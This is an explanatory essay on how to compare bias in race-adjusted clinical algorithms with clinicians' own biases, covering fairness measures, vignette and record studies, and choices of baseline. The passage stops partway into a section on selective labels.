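# Measuring AI bias against a human baseline: lessons from race-adjusted clinical algorithms

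## Clinical algorithms, race adjustment and the question of comparison

A clinical algorithm is any fixed rule, equation or trained model that turns a patient's data into an estimate or a recommendation for their care. Some are simple flowcharts, and others are artificial intelligence models (Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues, *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, 2025). The most familiar is probably the heart-risk calculator, which uses a patient's age, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking habits to estimate their chance of heart disease over the next ten years. For about a decade, the standard American version also required the patient's race. In Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), an internist describes finishing a half-hour visit, facing the prompt "Black, White, or other?" and having to ask or guess.

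Critics have good reason to call some race-adjusted clinical algorithms biased. But clinicians have biases too, and a biased algorithm may still be less biased than the clinician it replaces. This raises the question of what an algorithm's bias should be compared with.

Heart surgery illustrates the difficulty of comparing an algorithm's bias with a clinician's. *Should We Rely on AI to Help Avoid Bias in Patient Selection* (Binkley, Kemp and Scully, 2022) describes surgeons who overestimate the risk of an operation because of a patient's race or socioeconomic status, and who then may not offer major surgery that the patient needs. A risk calculator from the Society of Thoracic Surgeons could replace the surgeon's estimate, but it also uses race. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, 2020) reports that changing the entry for a low-risk bypass patient from white to Black raised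 the calculator's estimated risk of death from 0.492% to 0.586%, an increase of nearly a fifth. That might be a bias in the calculator, but it is impossible to tell from these two figures whether it is larger than the surgeon's. The comparison would require the surgeon's own estimates for the same patients and a count of how many died. Such measurements of clinicians' decisions, including their errors and group differences, make up a human baseline.

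Some other terms need fixing. A race adjustment is a term in a clinical algorithm that changes the result according to the patient's recorded race. The STONE score, which predicts whether a patient with flank pain has a kidney stone, adds 3 points out of 13 for anyone not recorded as Black, as many points as for blood in the urine. (When other researchers tried to validate the score, Vyas and colleagues note, race turned out not to predict stones at all.)

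A disparity is a difference between groups in care or health, whatever its cause. For example, Black and Latino patients who came to a Boston emergency department with heart failure were admitted to the cardiology service less often than white patients. Bias is a systematic error, or a difference in treatment not justified by need, that affects groups unequally. The surgeon who overestimates the risk for Black patients is biased. The Boston difference alone does not prove bias, because the patients may have had different needs. Bias is also possible when care is equal, because a sicker group that gets the same care as everyone else gets too little.

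### How race entered clinical equations

Claims about race and the body are much older than the equations. The Council of Medical Specialty Societies' *Reconsidering Race in Clinical Algorithms* (2023) traces them to Thomas Jefferson, who wrote that Black people had defective lungs and kidneys that secreted less. In the nineteenth century Samuel Cartwright, a plantation physician, measured lungs with the newly invented spirometer, reported that Black people had 20% less capacity, and used the figure to defend slavery. Within two months of the introduction of X-rays in 1895, American doctors were arguing that Black patients needed higher exposures. Manufacturers included the higher exposures in their dosing instructions, and nobody questioned the practice until 1968.

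Most present-day adjustments have a duller origin, in ordinary regression. Researchers collected patients' characteristics and outcomes and fitted an equation that predicts the outcome from a weighted sum of the characteristics. Where Black patients' outcomes still differed on average after the other inputs had done their work, the fit gave race a weight of its own, and the researchers kept it. The calculator for vaginal birth after a cesarean is a typical case. In simplified form it reads:

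log-odds of success = constant − 0.671 × (African American) + 0.888 × (earlier vaginal delivery) + other terms

Each bracket is 1 if the description fits the patient and 0 if it does not. A weight of −0.671 cuts the odds of success roughly in half. Fitting the equation does not explain why success was rarer among these women. The race term absorbs the effects of anything that differs between the groups and is missing from the equation, such as income or hospital practices. The developers chose to include race but left out marital status and type of insurance, which were also associated with success in the underlying study.

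Vyas and colleagues grant that this procedure follows "a defensible empirical logic", but they object to turning a correlation in the data into a term in a tool without explaining what race stands for. Developers often had no explanation. The thoracic surgeons wrote of their own models that "we do not know the underlying mechanism". Others offered a conjecture, such as greater muscle mass for the kidney equations. If the racial difference in the data comes mostly from the effects of racism, as Vyas and colleagues believe, an adjustment treats an injustice as a fixed fact about the patient and may steer care away from the people harmed by that injustice. They want developers to ask whether the evidence is robust, whether a plausible causal mechanism exists, and whether the adjustment would relieve inequities or make them worse.

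### The challenge since 2019

According to *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026), medical students led the early campaigns against race adjustment, and the murder of George Floyd in May 2020 gave them much wider support. Vyas and colleagues published their article that June, with a long table of race-adjusted tools. *Why clinical algorithms fall short on race* (Robeznieks) reports that the article prompted Richard Neal, then chair of the tax-writing committee of the US House of Representatives, to ask medical societies what they were doing about the misuse of race. *The Future of Race-Based Clinical Algorithms* (Becker) reports that two kidney organisations formed a task force in the summer of 2020 and that members of Congress asked the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality that September to review the matter.

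The agency's review, *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Health* (Tipton, Leas and Flores, 2023), was published in December 2023 and did not clearly support either side. According to the American Council on Science and Health's *Are Race-Based Medical Algorithms Scapegoats?*, 17 studies examined how algorithms affect disparities. Eleven found that an algorithm could worsen or perpetuate them, five found that it could reduce them, and one found no effect. That is limited evidence for judging tools used daily across a whole country.

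Adibi and Sadatsafavi, citing an online database, write that at least 42 clinical calculators use race or ethnicity as a predictor. Visweswaran, Sadhu and colleagues describe an earlier version of the database in *Clinical Algorithms with Race*. It listed 39 such calculators, along with six laboratory tests whose normal ranges differ by race. Race adjustment is still uncommon, however. *Assessing cardiovascular disease risk and social determinants of health* cites a systematic review of 363 heart-risk tools, about a tenth of which included race.

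By May 2026 medical societies had taken race out of four prominent families of tools:

- kidney function, on the advice of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology;
- lung function, where the American Thoracic Society and the European Respiratory Society now recommend one reference equation for everyone;
- heart risk, where the American Heart Association dropped race and added an index of neighbourhood deprivation;
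- vaginal birth after cesarean, where the research network behind the calculator removed race in 2021.

Britain's QRISK3 heart-risk calculator, by contrast, includes both deprivation and self-identified ethnicity, according to *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup*.

Two organisations refused to remove race from their models. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons (2020) replied to Neal that it knew of no objective evidence that its models made inequities worse. The other dispute was over FRAX, a calculator for the ten-year risk of a fracture, whose American version multiplies the risk by 0.43 for Black women, 0.50 for Asian women and 0.53 for Hispanic women. A task force of the American Society for Bone and Mineral Research (2024) recommended an American version without race, objecting that the tool rests mainly on data from older White women and may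 hide the risk in everyone else. The International Osteoporosis Foundation (2024) answered that hip fractures are up to 70% rarer among Black Americans than among White women. By its figures, removing race would reduce FRAX's accuracy at least as much as removing the patient's history of fractures, and would lead to people being treated unnecessarily. The foundation's working group included members of the FRAX team, so it was partly defending their own tool, but its argument is serious. Both organisations kept race because, they argued, the loss of accuracy would most harm the minority patients whom the reform was supposed to help.

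Each camp says its version is the fair one. Adibi and Sadatsafavi searched seven key documents in which medical societies addressed race in their algorithms, and found that none used the formal fairness measures that computer scientists had developed over the same years.

### Three measures of fairness

Diabetes screening is a convenient example. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) built risk models from survey and laboratory data on 18,000 American adults. They used an earlier estimate that screening is worth its costs when a patient's risk of diabetes exceeds 1.5%.

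Calibration means that patients with the same score have the same average outcome in every group. A diabetes risk model that left out race was not calibrated. Asian patients it scored at 1.15% risk had diabetes at a rate close to 2%, so they fell below the screening threshold even though they stood to benefit from a test. The model overestimated risk for White patients. A model that included race did not make these systematic errors.

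Another standard of fairness, equal error rates, requires the false negative rate and the false positive rate to match across groups. The false negative rate is the share of people with the disease whom the rule misses, and the false positive rate is the share of people without it whom the rule flags. With the race-aware model and the 1.5% line, the rule missed 1.7% of White patients with diabetes and under 0.1% of Asian patients with diabetes, so it failed this standard even though it met the calibration standard.

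Equal selection rates require only that a rule select the same share of each group. The race-aware rule selected 76% of White patients, 88% of Black patients, 90% of Hispanic patients and 93% of Asian patients. Screening the riskiest 85% of each group would equalize these rates, but the risk threshold would then be about 1% for White patients and 2.5% for Asian patients. Some White patients would be tested even though their risk is too low to justify it, and some Asian patients whose risk does justify a test would not get one. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues conclude that forcing rates to be equal can hurt every group. That seems right for diabetes, where the survey measured the disease well and a health system can afford to test anyone who would benefit. They accept that the question is harder when resources are scarce.

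In the technical literature calibration goes under the name of sufficiency, equal error rates under separation, and equal selection rates under independence.

### Why the measures conflict

The conflict came to light outside medicine. In 2016 journalists showed that COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, gave higher risk scores to Black defendants than to white ones, even among people who did not reoffend. The developers replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Both sides' figures were correct. *Predictably unequal* (Paulus and Kent, 2020) shows the problem in medicine with an example that needs only arithmetic.

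Suppose two groups have 100 people each, and 20 people in group A and 30 in group B have a disease. A test flags 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy in both groups. The last column of the table shows a changed test for group B, whose results indicate about the same chance of disease as they do in group A.

| Per 100 people | Group A | Group B, same test | Group B, changed test |
|---|---|---|---|
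| Ill and flagged | 16 of 20 | 24 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Healthy but flagged | 16 of 80 (20%) | 14 of 70 (20%) | 27 of 70 (39%) |
| Ill among the flagged | 16 of 32 (50%) | 24 of 38 (63%) | 27 of 54 (50%) |
| Ill among the rest | 4 of 68 (6%) | 6 of 62 (10%) | 3 of 46 (7%) |

When both groups take the same test, their error rates are equal, but a positive result means a 50% chance of illness in group A and a 63% chance in group B. The changed test makes a positive result mean the same chance of illness in both groups, but it nearly doubles false alarms among healthy members of group B. Selection rates differ between the groups with either test.

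The reason is a short piece of algebra:

odds of illness after a positive result = odds before the test × (share of the ill flagged ÷ share of the healthy flagged)

For group A this gives 20/80 × 4 = 1, which is a 50% chance. For group B it gives 30/70 × 4 ≈ 1.71, or 63%. The second factor is the same for both groups because the error rates are equal, so if the first factor differs, the product differs too. The chances can be equal only if the disease is equally common in both groups or the test never errs. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan in 2016 and Chouldechova in 2017 proved general versions of this result, known together as the impossibility theorem.

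Unequal error rates alone therefore do not show that an algorithm is biased. They appear in any well-calibrated tool when the disease is more common in one group. Paulus and Kent also argue that no outcome-based measure can establish whether a process is fair, because fairness depends on what caused the difference. The same algebra applies to a doctor who sorts patients into high and low risk by judgment, so a comparison between doctor and algorithm is useful only if it applies the same measure to both.

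### Replacing a judgment, informing it, or feeding a rule

How much this matters to a patient depends on how the algorithm's output is used. Suppose doctors at a clinic used to choose whom to send for a diabetes test, and the clinic now invites everyone above the 1.5% threshold. The algorithm has replaced the doctors' judgment, so the obvious comparison is with their earlier choices.

The birth calculator gives a woman and her doctor a percentage to discuss, and they can set it aside. The American Psychiatric Association (2020), in its answer to Neal's committee, favoured joint decisions of this kind over ones that people accept because the "computer says so". A bias in the percentage does harm only to the extent that it changes the decision. To measure that effect, researchers have to compare the decisions clinicians make with and without the calculator.

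In other cases, decisions follow a set rule based on the algorithm's number. A kidney function estimate below a cut-off can make a patient eligible for the transplant list. According to Adibi and Sadatsafavi, a lung function result can affect a firefighter's employment, the size of a disability payment and a patient's priority for a lung transplant. People exercise little judgment at that step, so a human baseline is of little help. It is more useful to compare the algorithm's result with the true value and with the previous formula's result.

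Paulus and Kent distinguish between using an estimate to choose a patient's treatment and using it to ration something scarce. In the first case, the doctor and patient both want the most accurate estimate they can get, so they have a reason to include race if it improves accuracy. In the second, every patient wants the score that secures the scarce resource, and accuracy no longer settles who should have it. The same race adjustment can also be used in both kinds of decision. In the clinic, a lower expected lung capacity for Black patients can hide disease, but in 1978 American regulators required such an adjustment in cotton mills to stop employers from turning Black applicants away.

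## How bias in clinicians' decisions is measured

A single decision rarely reveals bias. A doctor who sends a white patient for a heart test and tells a Black patient to come back next week may be right about both. Researchers therefore either show many clinicians the same case and change only the patient's identity, or look for patterns across thousands of real decisions. The two methods often disagree, so whether an algorithm seems more biased than clinicians can depend on which method was used to set the human baseline.

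### Vignette studies

In a vignette study, clinicians judge written or filmed cases that differ only in who the patient is. Researchers randomly assign each clinician a version, so a difference in their answers too large to be due to chance must be caused by the version they saw.

*The Effect of Race and Sex on Physicians' Recommendations for Cardiac Catheterization* (Schulman, Berlin and colleagues, 1999) is an early and widely publicized example. The researchers filmed eight actors, one for each combination of race, sex and age (55 or 70), describing chest pain. The actors used the same scripts and hand movements and wore the same hospital gowns. At two medical conferences, 720 primary care physicians each watched one interview, saw the patient's test results, and decided whether to refer the patient for cardiac catheterization, in which a doctor threads a thin tube to the heart to look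 for narrowed arteries. The physicians knew that the study was about clinical decisions but not that it was about race and sex.

The doctors referred 90.6% of white patients and 84.7% of Black patients. Just before deciding, they had estimated nearly the same chance of heart disease for both groups (87.4% for white patients and 86.2% for Black patients), so a belief that Black patients were less likely to have the disease does not explain the gap in referrals.

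Schulman and colleagues summarized the result as an odds ratio of 0.6. The odds of referral are the share of patients who get one divided by the share who do not:

odds ratio = (84.7 ÷ 15.3) ÷ (90.6 ÷ 9.4) = 5.5 ÷ 9.6 ≈ 0.6

The press took this to mean that Black patients were "40% less likely" to get a referral. They were 7% less likely, since 84.7 ÷ 90.6 is about 0.93. An odds ratio comes close to the ratio of the percentages only when the event is rare, and here it happened to about nine patients in ten. Dartmouth Medicine's *Race in cardiac care* tells how three researchers, Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch, noticed the problem after a television report and published a correction in the same journal five months later. The journal's editors admitted that they should have kept odds ratios out of the abstract and that the evidence of racism and sexism in the study "was overstated".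 (The same figures can also sound worse than 7%. The share of patients who got no referral rose from 9.4% to 15.3%, or by nearly two thirds. It is safest to give the two percentages.)

The correction also changed which patients appeared to be disadvantaged. Physicians referred white men, white women and Black men at the same rate, 90.6%, and Black women at 78.8%. With 180 physicians in each group, the difference is about 21 referrals, and according to Woloshin it came largely from one actress, who played the older Black woman. Because only one actor played each part, nobody can separate the effect of race and sex from the effect of that actress's manner. Young and Matthews (2026) use two names per group for this reason when they give pain cases to language models in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*

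Actors who follow the same script can still make different impressions on physicians. All the actors of a given age had the same occupation and insurance, yet physicians rated the Black actors' social and economic standing lower. This may matter a good deal, because Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz (2012) found in *Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others’ Pain* that people, including registered nurses, assume that Black people feel less pain, and traced the assumption to perceived status rather than to race itself.

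Two of those three researchers later studied the same question in medical trainees. In *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations, and false beliefs*, Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues (2016) gave 222 white medical students and residents two written cases, an ankle fracture and a kidney stone. One patient was Black and the other was white. The trainees rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and proposed a painkiller. The researchers counted an opioid or similar drug as the accurate answer, because at least eight of ten experienced physicians had chosen one for each case. The trainees then judged 15 statements about biological differences between Black and white people, and the researchers used 11 of these statements to measure false beliefs.

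Half of the trainees marked at least one of the 11 false statements as possibly, probably or definitely true. The one they accepted most often was that Black people have thicker skin (40% of first-year students and 25% of residents). Trainees one standard deviation above average in false beliefs rated the Black patient's pain about half a point lower than the white patient's, and were 15 percentage points less accurate in choosing a painkiller for the Black patient. Trainees one standard deviation below average rated the Black patient's pain about half a point higher, and their painkiller choices were about equally accurate for both patients.

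Race alone made no significant difference across the whole group, a finding that later accounts tend to omit. *Eliminating Explicit and Implicit Biases in Health Care*, a review, describes the study as showing that white trainees were more likely to rate Black patients as feeling less pain, and to believe that Black patients have smaller brains. In fact, 2% of first-year students, 1% of second-year students and none of the more senior trainees accepted the statement about brains. The treatment result is also somewhat fragile, since it narrowly missed statistical significance in two of Hoffman and colleagues' alternative models. Because they measured beliefs rather than assigning them, the study cannot show that the beliefs caused the worse treatment.

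Some vignette studies find a difference in the unexpected direction. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 physicians a video of a patient with chest pain, who was either a white man or a Black woman. Before seeing any AI advice, the physicians answered 63% of the clinical questions correctly for the Black woman and 47% for the white man, although an earlier study with the same case had reported bias in the expected direction. Such results seem to be in the minority. In the systematic review *Implicit bias in healthcare professionals*, 20 of the 25 studies that looked for different responses to different kinds of patient found some bias against the characteristic they examined.

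### Treatment records

Treatment records show what clinicians did with real patients, but those patients differ in more than race. Researchers therefore use regression to compare patients with similar diagnoses, pain scores, ages and insurance. In one older study that Hoffman and colleagues cite, emergency departments treating broken limbs gave painkillers to 57% of Black patients and 74% of white patients, although the two groups reported similar pain.

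*Time to take stock* (2012) pools two decades of American studies of this kind. For pain that did not come from injury or surgery, the odds ratio for receiving an opioid was 0.66 for Black patients compared with white patients (95% confidence interval 0.59 to 0.75). If half of white patients receive an opioid, this odds ratio means that about 40% of Black patients do.

*Racial Disparities in Opioid Prescribing in the United States* (Hirani, Benkli and colleagues, 2024), an update, gives a milder odds ratio of 0.83, which means about 45% of Black patients receiving opioids on the same assumption. It includes the 2012 result, so it is not fully independent evidence. Results also varied between cohorts. Black patients were less likely to receive opioids in seven of the 15 and more likely in one, and the other seven showed no significant difference. For painkillers of any kind, the pooled difference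 was not significant.

The choice of outcome can reverse the finding. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Pain Management of Children* covers 8,347 children who came to a Boston emergency department with limb fractures. After adjustment for pain score and other factors, Black children had 0.61 times white children's odds of receiving an opioid, but they were more likely to receive a painkiller of any kind. *A scoping review on the relationship between race/ethnicity and the receipt of supportive care medications* describes two studies in other settings that found no racial difference, one in opioid use among women with advanced breast cancer and the other in the appropriateness of pain medication in hospices.

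Researchers can adjust only for what the record contains, and the record is sometimes biased. Hoffman and colleagues cite a study in which physicians underestimated pain, compared with the patients' own ratings, for 47% of Black patients and 33.5% of other patients. If researchers adjust for a physician's estimate of pain, they treat that error as a fact about the patient, and the measured disparity is smaller than the real one. They can also make the opposite mistake, because an unrecorded difference in illness can look like bias.

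Researchers cannot tell from records alone which group received the right care. Part of the opioid gap probably comes from clinicians overprescribing to white patients. Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch similarly thought it implausible that nearly 90% of the filmed patients needed catheterization, which carries its own risks.

### Outcome tests

An outcome test is meant to settle that question by checking what happened to the patients clinicians chose to treat. Suppose catheterization finds a serious blockage in 60% of the white patients who undergo it and 70% of the Black patients. That suggests doctors required stronger signs of disease before referring a Black patient. If they had used the same standard for Black patients as for white patients, they would have referred more Black patients with moderate signs, and a smaller share of the Black patients they referred would have had blockages.

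The outcome test is attractive because researchers do not need to know everything the doctor knew. But they observe the average result among all treated patients, while the threshold for treatment determines the risk of those who only just qualified. Suppose every doctor refers anyone with at least a 50% chance of a blockage. If half of the referred white patients have a 55% chance and half have a 65% chance, catheterization will find blockages in 60% of them. If the referred Black patients divide equally between 55% and 85%, it will find blockages in 70%. The outcome test would then indicate bias even though doctors applied the same threshold to both groups.

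A difference in how common the disease is can mislead in the same way, as in the two-group example from Paulus and Kent. The opposite error, which hides a real double standard, can also occur.

A better version compares only patients close to the threshold, such as those a strict doctor would turn away and a lenient one would treat. This requires many doctors and some assurance that they see similar patients. Even then, the outcomes of untreated patients often remain unknown, a problem called selective labels.

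### Implicit association tests

Other researchers measure the clinician's attitudes instead of the decision. In the implicit association test, which dates from 1998, a person sorts words and pictures into categories as fast as possible. *Gaps in Measuring and Mitigating Implicit Bias in Healthcare* gives the example of someone who responds faster when the word "violence" is paired with a Black face than with a white one. The score is a standardized difference in response times.

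Most groups of clinicians show a preference for white people on this test. *A decade of studying implicit racial/ethnic bias in healthcare providers* (2017) reviews 37 studies, 31 of which found a bias against Black, Hispanic, American Indian or dark-skinned people. It is much less clear whether the scores predict what clinicians do. *A Systematic Review of the Impact of Physician Implicit Racial Bias* (Dehon, Weiss and colleagues, 2017) found nine studies, with 1,910 participants, that compared physicians' scores with their clinical decisions. Only two reported a link, and both were of low quality. Dehon and colleagues concluded that the bias does not appear to affect decisions.

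*A decade of studying implicit racial/ethnic bias in healthcare providers* gives more support to a link between clinicians' implicit bias and the care they provide. Of 14 studies with vignettes or simulated patients, six found a significant link and eight did not. The review covers more professions and counts outcomes such as empathy, which probably explains some of the disagreement. All seven of its studies of real conversations found that clinicians with higher implicit bias scores communicated worse with patients. Of the two studies of real clinical outcomes, one found a link and the other did not.

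*Is physician implicit bias associated with differences in care by patient race* (Fiscella, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) used a more realistic design. Black and white actors made 183 visits to 90 physicians, who had agreed to take part but did not know when an actor would come. The actors posed as men with advanced lung cancer whose medication no longer controlled their pain. Physicians prescribed no opioid in 30% of visits by Black actors and 22% of those by white actors, a gap that chance could easily produce in a study of this size.

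The physicians took an implicit association test after the visits. Those with higher scores tended to prescribe more often to white actors and slightly less often to Black actors, while those with low scores favoured the Black actors. Neither trend was significant alone, but the difference between them was (p = 0.029). Fiscella and colleagues used an unvalidated version of the test and did not correct for the number of outcomes they examined. Their result is suggestive but needs replication.

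Test scores are a poor baseline for comparison with an algorithm, even if they do predict something. They measure how quickly a physician associates two ideas, whereas an algorithm produces an estimate or a recommendation, and the two have no common unit.

### Language in notes and visits

Clinicians' attitudes can also show in their notes. Researchers can list words that blame or doubt a patient, such as "noncompliant" or "claims", and count how often they occur in the notes of each group. This method can cover a very large number of patients, using notes written during routine care rather than for an experiment. But the words may be accurate. A patient described as noncompliant may have stopped taking the pills, perhaps because they cost too much. A count also does not show that a word changed anyone's care, though later readers may act on it. Young and Matthews cite an audit of emergency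 triage in which stigmatizing language shifted language models towards less aggressive treatment.

Recordings of scripted visits avoid part of this difficulty, because the patient's side of the conversation stays nearly constant. Fiscella and colleagues secretly recorded their actors' visits to physicians who had consented in advance, and removed racial identifiers from the transcripts before coders scored them. Physicians with higher implicit bias scores tended to explore white actors' pain more fully relative to Black actors' pain, a pattern similar to the one for opioids. The researchers found no such pattern in routine questions about pain, in discussion of the prognosis or in how often physicians cut the patient off.

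### Why real care can differ more than vignettes

A vignette isolates one decision by one clinician, but much of a disparity can arise elsewhere, for example from differences between hospitals. Suppose one hospital gives opioids to 60% of its pain patients and another to 40%, and neither treats Black and white patients differently. If 70% of white patients go to the first hospital and 70% of Black patients go to the second, then 54% of white patients and 46% of Black patients receive opioids overall. The odds ratio is 0.73, which is between the two pooled estimates above. A vignette study at either hospital would still correctly find no bias.

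Vignettes end with the clinician's decision, so they don't measure whether a patient can find a pharmacy that stocks the drug. *Distribution of opioid analgesics by community racial/ethnic and socioeconomic profiles, 2011-2021* reports that among the most deprived American communities, opioid supply was 78 morphine milligram equivalents where most residents were not white and 134 where most were white. These figures reflect both doctors' prescribing and pharmacies' stocking. The researchers told Pharmacy Times that earlier studies had pointed to pharmacies' expectations of low demand and fears of fraud and theft as reasons for low stocks.

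Clinicians may also behave better in an experiment than in practice. Fiscella and colleagues suggest that a written case invites deliberate reasoning, while a real visit leaves more to automatic reactions. Time pressure plausibly widens this gap, since a participant reading a single case has no other patients waiting. Goh and colleagues offer observation as one possible reason for their unexpected result, because their physicians answered on a video call while a researcher watched. Hoffman's trainees each saw one Black and one white patient, with race stated in the case, so some may have guessed what the study was about.

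Small effects accumulate. If getting a treatment takes four steps, and Black patients are 7% less likely to pass each one, they are about 25% less likely to get the treatment. A vignette study of any one step would measure only the 7% difference.

The larger figure from the records is still not the better baseline. An algorithm that replaces one decision will not change which hospital a patient attends or what the local pharmacy stocks. Comparing it with the whole disparity would blame the clinician for the effects of such factors, and would make the algorithm look better than it is.

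### Variation between clinicians

Clinicians given the same case often disagree. When 50 physicians in Goh and colleagues' study first assessed a patient with chest pain, 12% correctly chose to send the patient to the emergency department, 62% ordered an urgent stress test within two or three days, and 26% proposed a return visit in a week. This spread is far wider than most racial differences that researchers are trying to detect.

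Pain ratings vary widely as well. Deb and Rodman (2024), in *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, reused the ratings from Hoffman's trainees as a human baseline for two language models. The median rating was 8, and the middle half ran from 6 to 9. Some of that variation comes from using two different cases, but the spread is still much larger than the half-point racial difference among trainees with many false beliefs.

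Clinicians also differ in the direction of their bias. In Hoffman's study, trainees with many false beliefs and those with few erred in opposite directions, and their errors roughly cancelled. An average racial gap near zero can therefore mean that no clinician is biased, or that a Black patient's treatment depends on who is on duty. A human baseline should include the spread of clinicians' decisions and of their racial gaps, as well as the average. The spread could show, for example, that an algorithm with a small, constant gap is fairer than most clinicians but less fair than the best third.

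Measuring even the average takes a large sample. For a yes-or-no decision, a standard approximation for the number of clinicians needed per group, if each judges one patient, is:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

Here p and q are the rates for the two groups, and the constant gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Schulman and colleagues planned their study to detect a gap of 15 percentage points, which they calculated would take 288 physicians from each conference. They found a gap of about 6 points. By the formula, detecting a gap that size reliably takes about 480 physicians per group, and they had 360. Detecting a gap between 50% and 45% takes about 1,560 per group. With 25 physicians per group, as in Goh and colleagues' trial, only a gap of nearly 40 points would show up reliably in a single yes-or-no decision, so a null result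 from a study that small is very weak evidence of fairness.

Asking each clinician to judge more patients makes the estimate of bias more precise, but by less than the same number of independent judgments would, because one person's answers resemble each other. In Fiscella and colleagues' study of opioid decisions, about 27% of the otherwise unexplained variation lay between physicians. Since each physician saw actors of only one race, the 183 visits carried roughly as much information as 144 independent ones. Showing every clinician patients of both races keeps differences in how strict clinicians are overall from affecting the comparison. It is also the only way to measure the gap between how an individual clinician treats patients of each race. However, it makes the study's purpose easier to guess, which mixing the cases of interest among many unrelated ones would help prevent.

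The participants must also resemble the people whose decisions the algorithm would take over. Schulman and colleagues recruited volunteers at conferences, Goh and colleagues used Stanford email lists, and Hoffman's medical students all attended one university. A hospital that wants to know whether a triage algorithm is fairer than its own staff would need at least several hundred decisions from clinicians who do triage, covering a range of cases, with several patients representing each group.

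## Choosing what the algorithm is compared with

A hospital that has measured its own clinicians' decisions still has to decide whether those decisions are the right baseline for an algorithm. Suppose 100 patients in each of two groups, X and Y, need a certain treatment. Clinicians working without help identify 60 of them in group X and 80 in group Y. Algorithm A identifies 75 in group X and 90 in group Y, and algorithm B identifies 62 and 95.

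Either algorithm would find more patients in both groups than the clinicians do. A narrows the gap between the groups from 20 patients to 15, while B widens it to 33. Group X remains worse served whichever one the hospital buys. (The example assumes that every system wrongly flags the same number of healthy people. Otherwise an algorithm could find all 200 patients by flagging everyone.)

### Five baselines

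The most demanding baseline is the patient's true state. Comparing a system with it shows how many people in need the system misses, and whether it misses more of them in one group. A misses 25 people in group X and 10 in group Y, so it is biased by this standard, as are B and the clinicians. Researchers need a way to establish who needed treatment, even among people nobody treated, that is equally accurate in both groups. Kidney researchers can do this by tracking a marker substance as it clears from the body, but pain researchers have no comparable method.

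To decide whether to hand a decision over to an algorithm, a hospital can compare the algorithm with its unaided clinicians. Both A and B are better than the clinicians for each group, but A increases equality between the groups and B reduces it. To make this comparison, the hospital needs to know what its clinicians decided for the same patients, or for similar patients assigned at random, and how those patients fared.

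Often the algorithm would replace an earlier formula. Suppose the hospital already uses one that finds 70 patients in group X and 78 in group Y. A would still find more patients in both groups, but it would widen the gap between them from 8 patients to 15. B would find eight fewer patients in group X than the earlier formula does. This is usually the cheapest comparison because analysts can run both formulas on the same stored records without asking clinicians to make any decisions. They still need true outcomes to know which formula is more accurate, and the comparison doesn't show whether the old formula was better than a clinician.

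Most clinical algorithms only advise a clinician, who then decides. Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, argue that a patient has a complaint about fairness only if this final decision is unfair. In the example, suppose clinicians using A accept most of its alerts for group Y but overrule more of them for group X, and so find 70 cases in X and 92 in Y. The gap of 22 is slightly wider than with no algorithm. Suppose also that B tends to pick out patients whom clinicians overlook, so that clinicians using B find 80 and 96. B is then the better algorithm to give these clinicians, although it was weaker than A on its own. Grote and Keeling describe an online experiment with a result similar to the one supposed for A, in which people shown the same risk score judged Black defendants more harshly than white ones. A hospital that wants to measure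 such effects should ideally choose at random which cases come with advice.

The last baseline is the care and health that people would have without injustice. Suppose 30 of the 100 patients in group X would never have fallen ill if they had breathed the same air as group Y. Even an algorithm that found all 200 patients would not have prevented those 30 illnesses. Paulus and Kent describe two competing aims in antidiscrimination law that help explain why people disagree about this baseline. The aim of anticlassification is to stop decision makers from treating individuals unfairly because of their group, and an accurate algorithm could satisfy it. The aim of antisubordination is to end unequal status between groups, which may require giving group X more than equal accuracy.

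The data for this baseline are the hardest to obtain, since nobody can observe a society without the injustice. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues doubt that anyone can say precisely what it means to imagine a person with a different race. They add that, in many situations, one prominent causal definition of fairness permits only an algorithm that makes the same decision about everyone, whatever their risk. These objections are a good reason to avoid asking what would have happened if a patient had been white, but they are weaker against asking what would have happened with cleaner air or better insurance, because air quality and insurance do change and researchers can study the results.

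### Absolute and relative gaps

The verdict also depends on the arithmetic. The table gives three versions of the gap for each system in the example.

| System | Found in X | Found in Y | Difference | Found in X ÷ found in Y | Missed in X ÷ missed in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 60 | 80 | 20 | 0.75 | 2.0 |
| Earlier formula | 70 | 78 | 8 | 0.90 | 1.4 |
| Algorithm A | 75 | 90 | 15 | 0.83 | 2.5 |
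| Algorithm B | 62 | 95 | 33 | 0.65 | 7.6 |
| Clinicians with A | 70 | 92 | 22 | 0.76 | 3.8 |
| Clinicians with B | 80 | 96 | 16 | 0.83 | 5.0 |

Compared with clinicians alone, A reduces the difference between the groups and brings the ratio of patients found closer to 1. But a patient in group X is now two and a half times as likely to be missed as one in group Y, up from twice as likely. A's vendor could truthfully report that it narrows the gap, and a critic that it worsens the relative disparity in missed patients. This conflict arises whenever misses fall by more in absolute terms in the worse-off group than in the other group, but by a smaller proportion. When clinicians use A, the difference grows even though the ratio of patients found improves very slightly.

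No single column is the correct one. The difference is probably most useful to a hospital because it counts people, but reporting both groups' rates is safest, as with the catheterization referrals.

### Selective labels

All these comparisons use outcomes, but for many patients no outcome exists. Suppose 1,000 people come to an emergency department with chest pain. Doctors send 200 of them for a heart test, which finds a blocked artery in 40. An algorithm would also have chosen 200 people for the test, including 120 whom the doctors tested and 80 whom they sent home untested.

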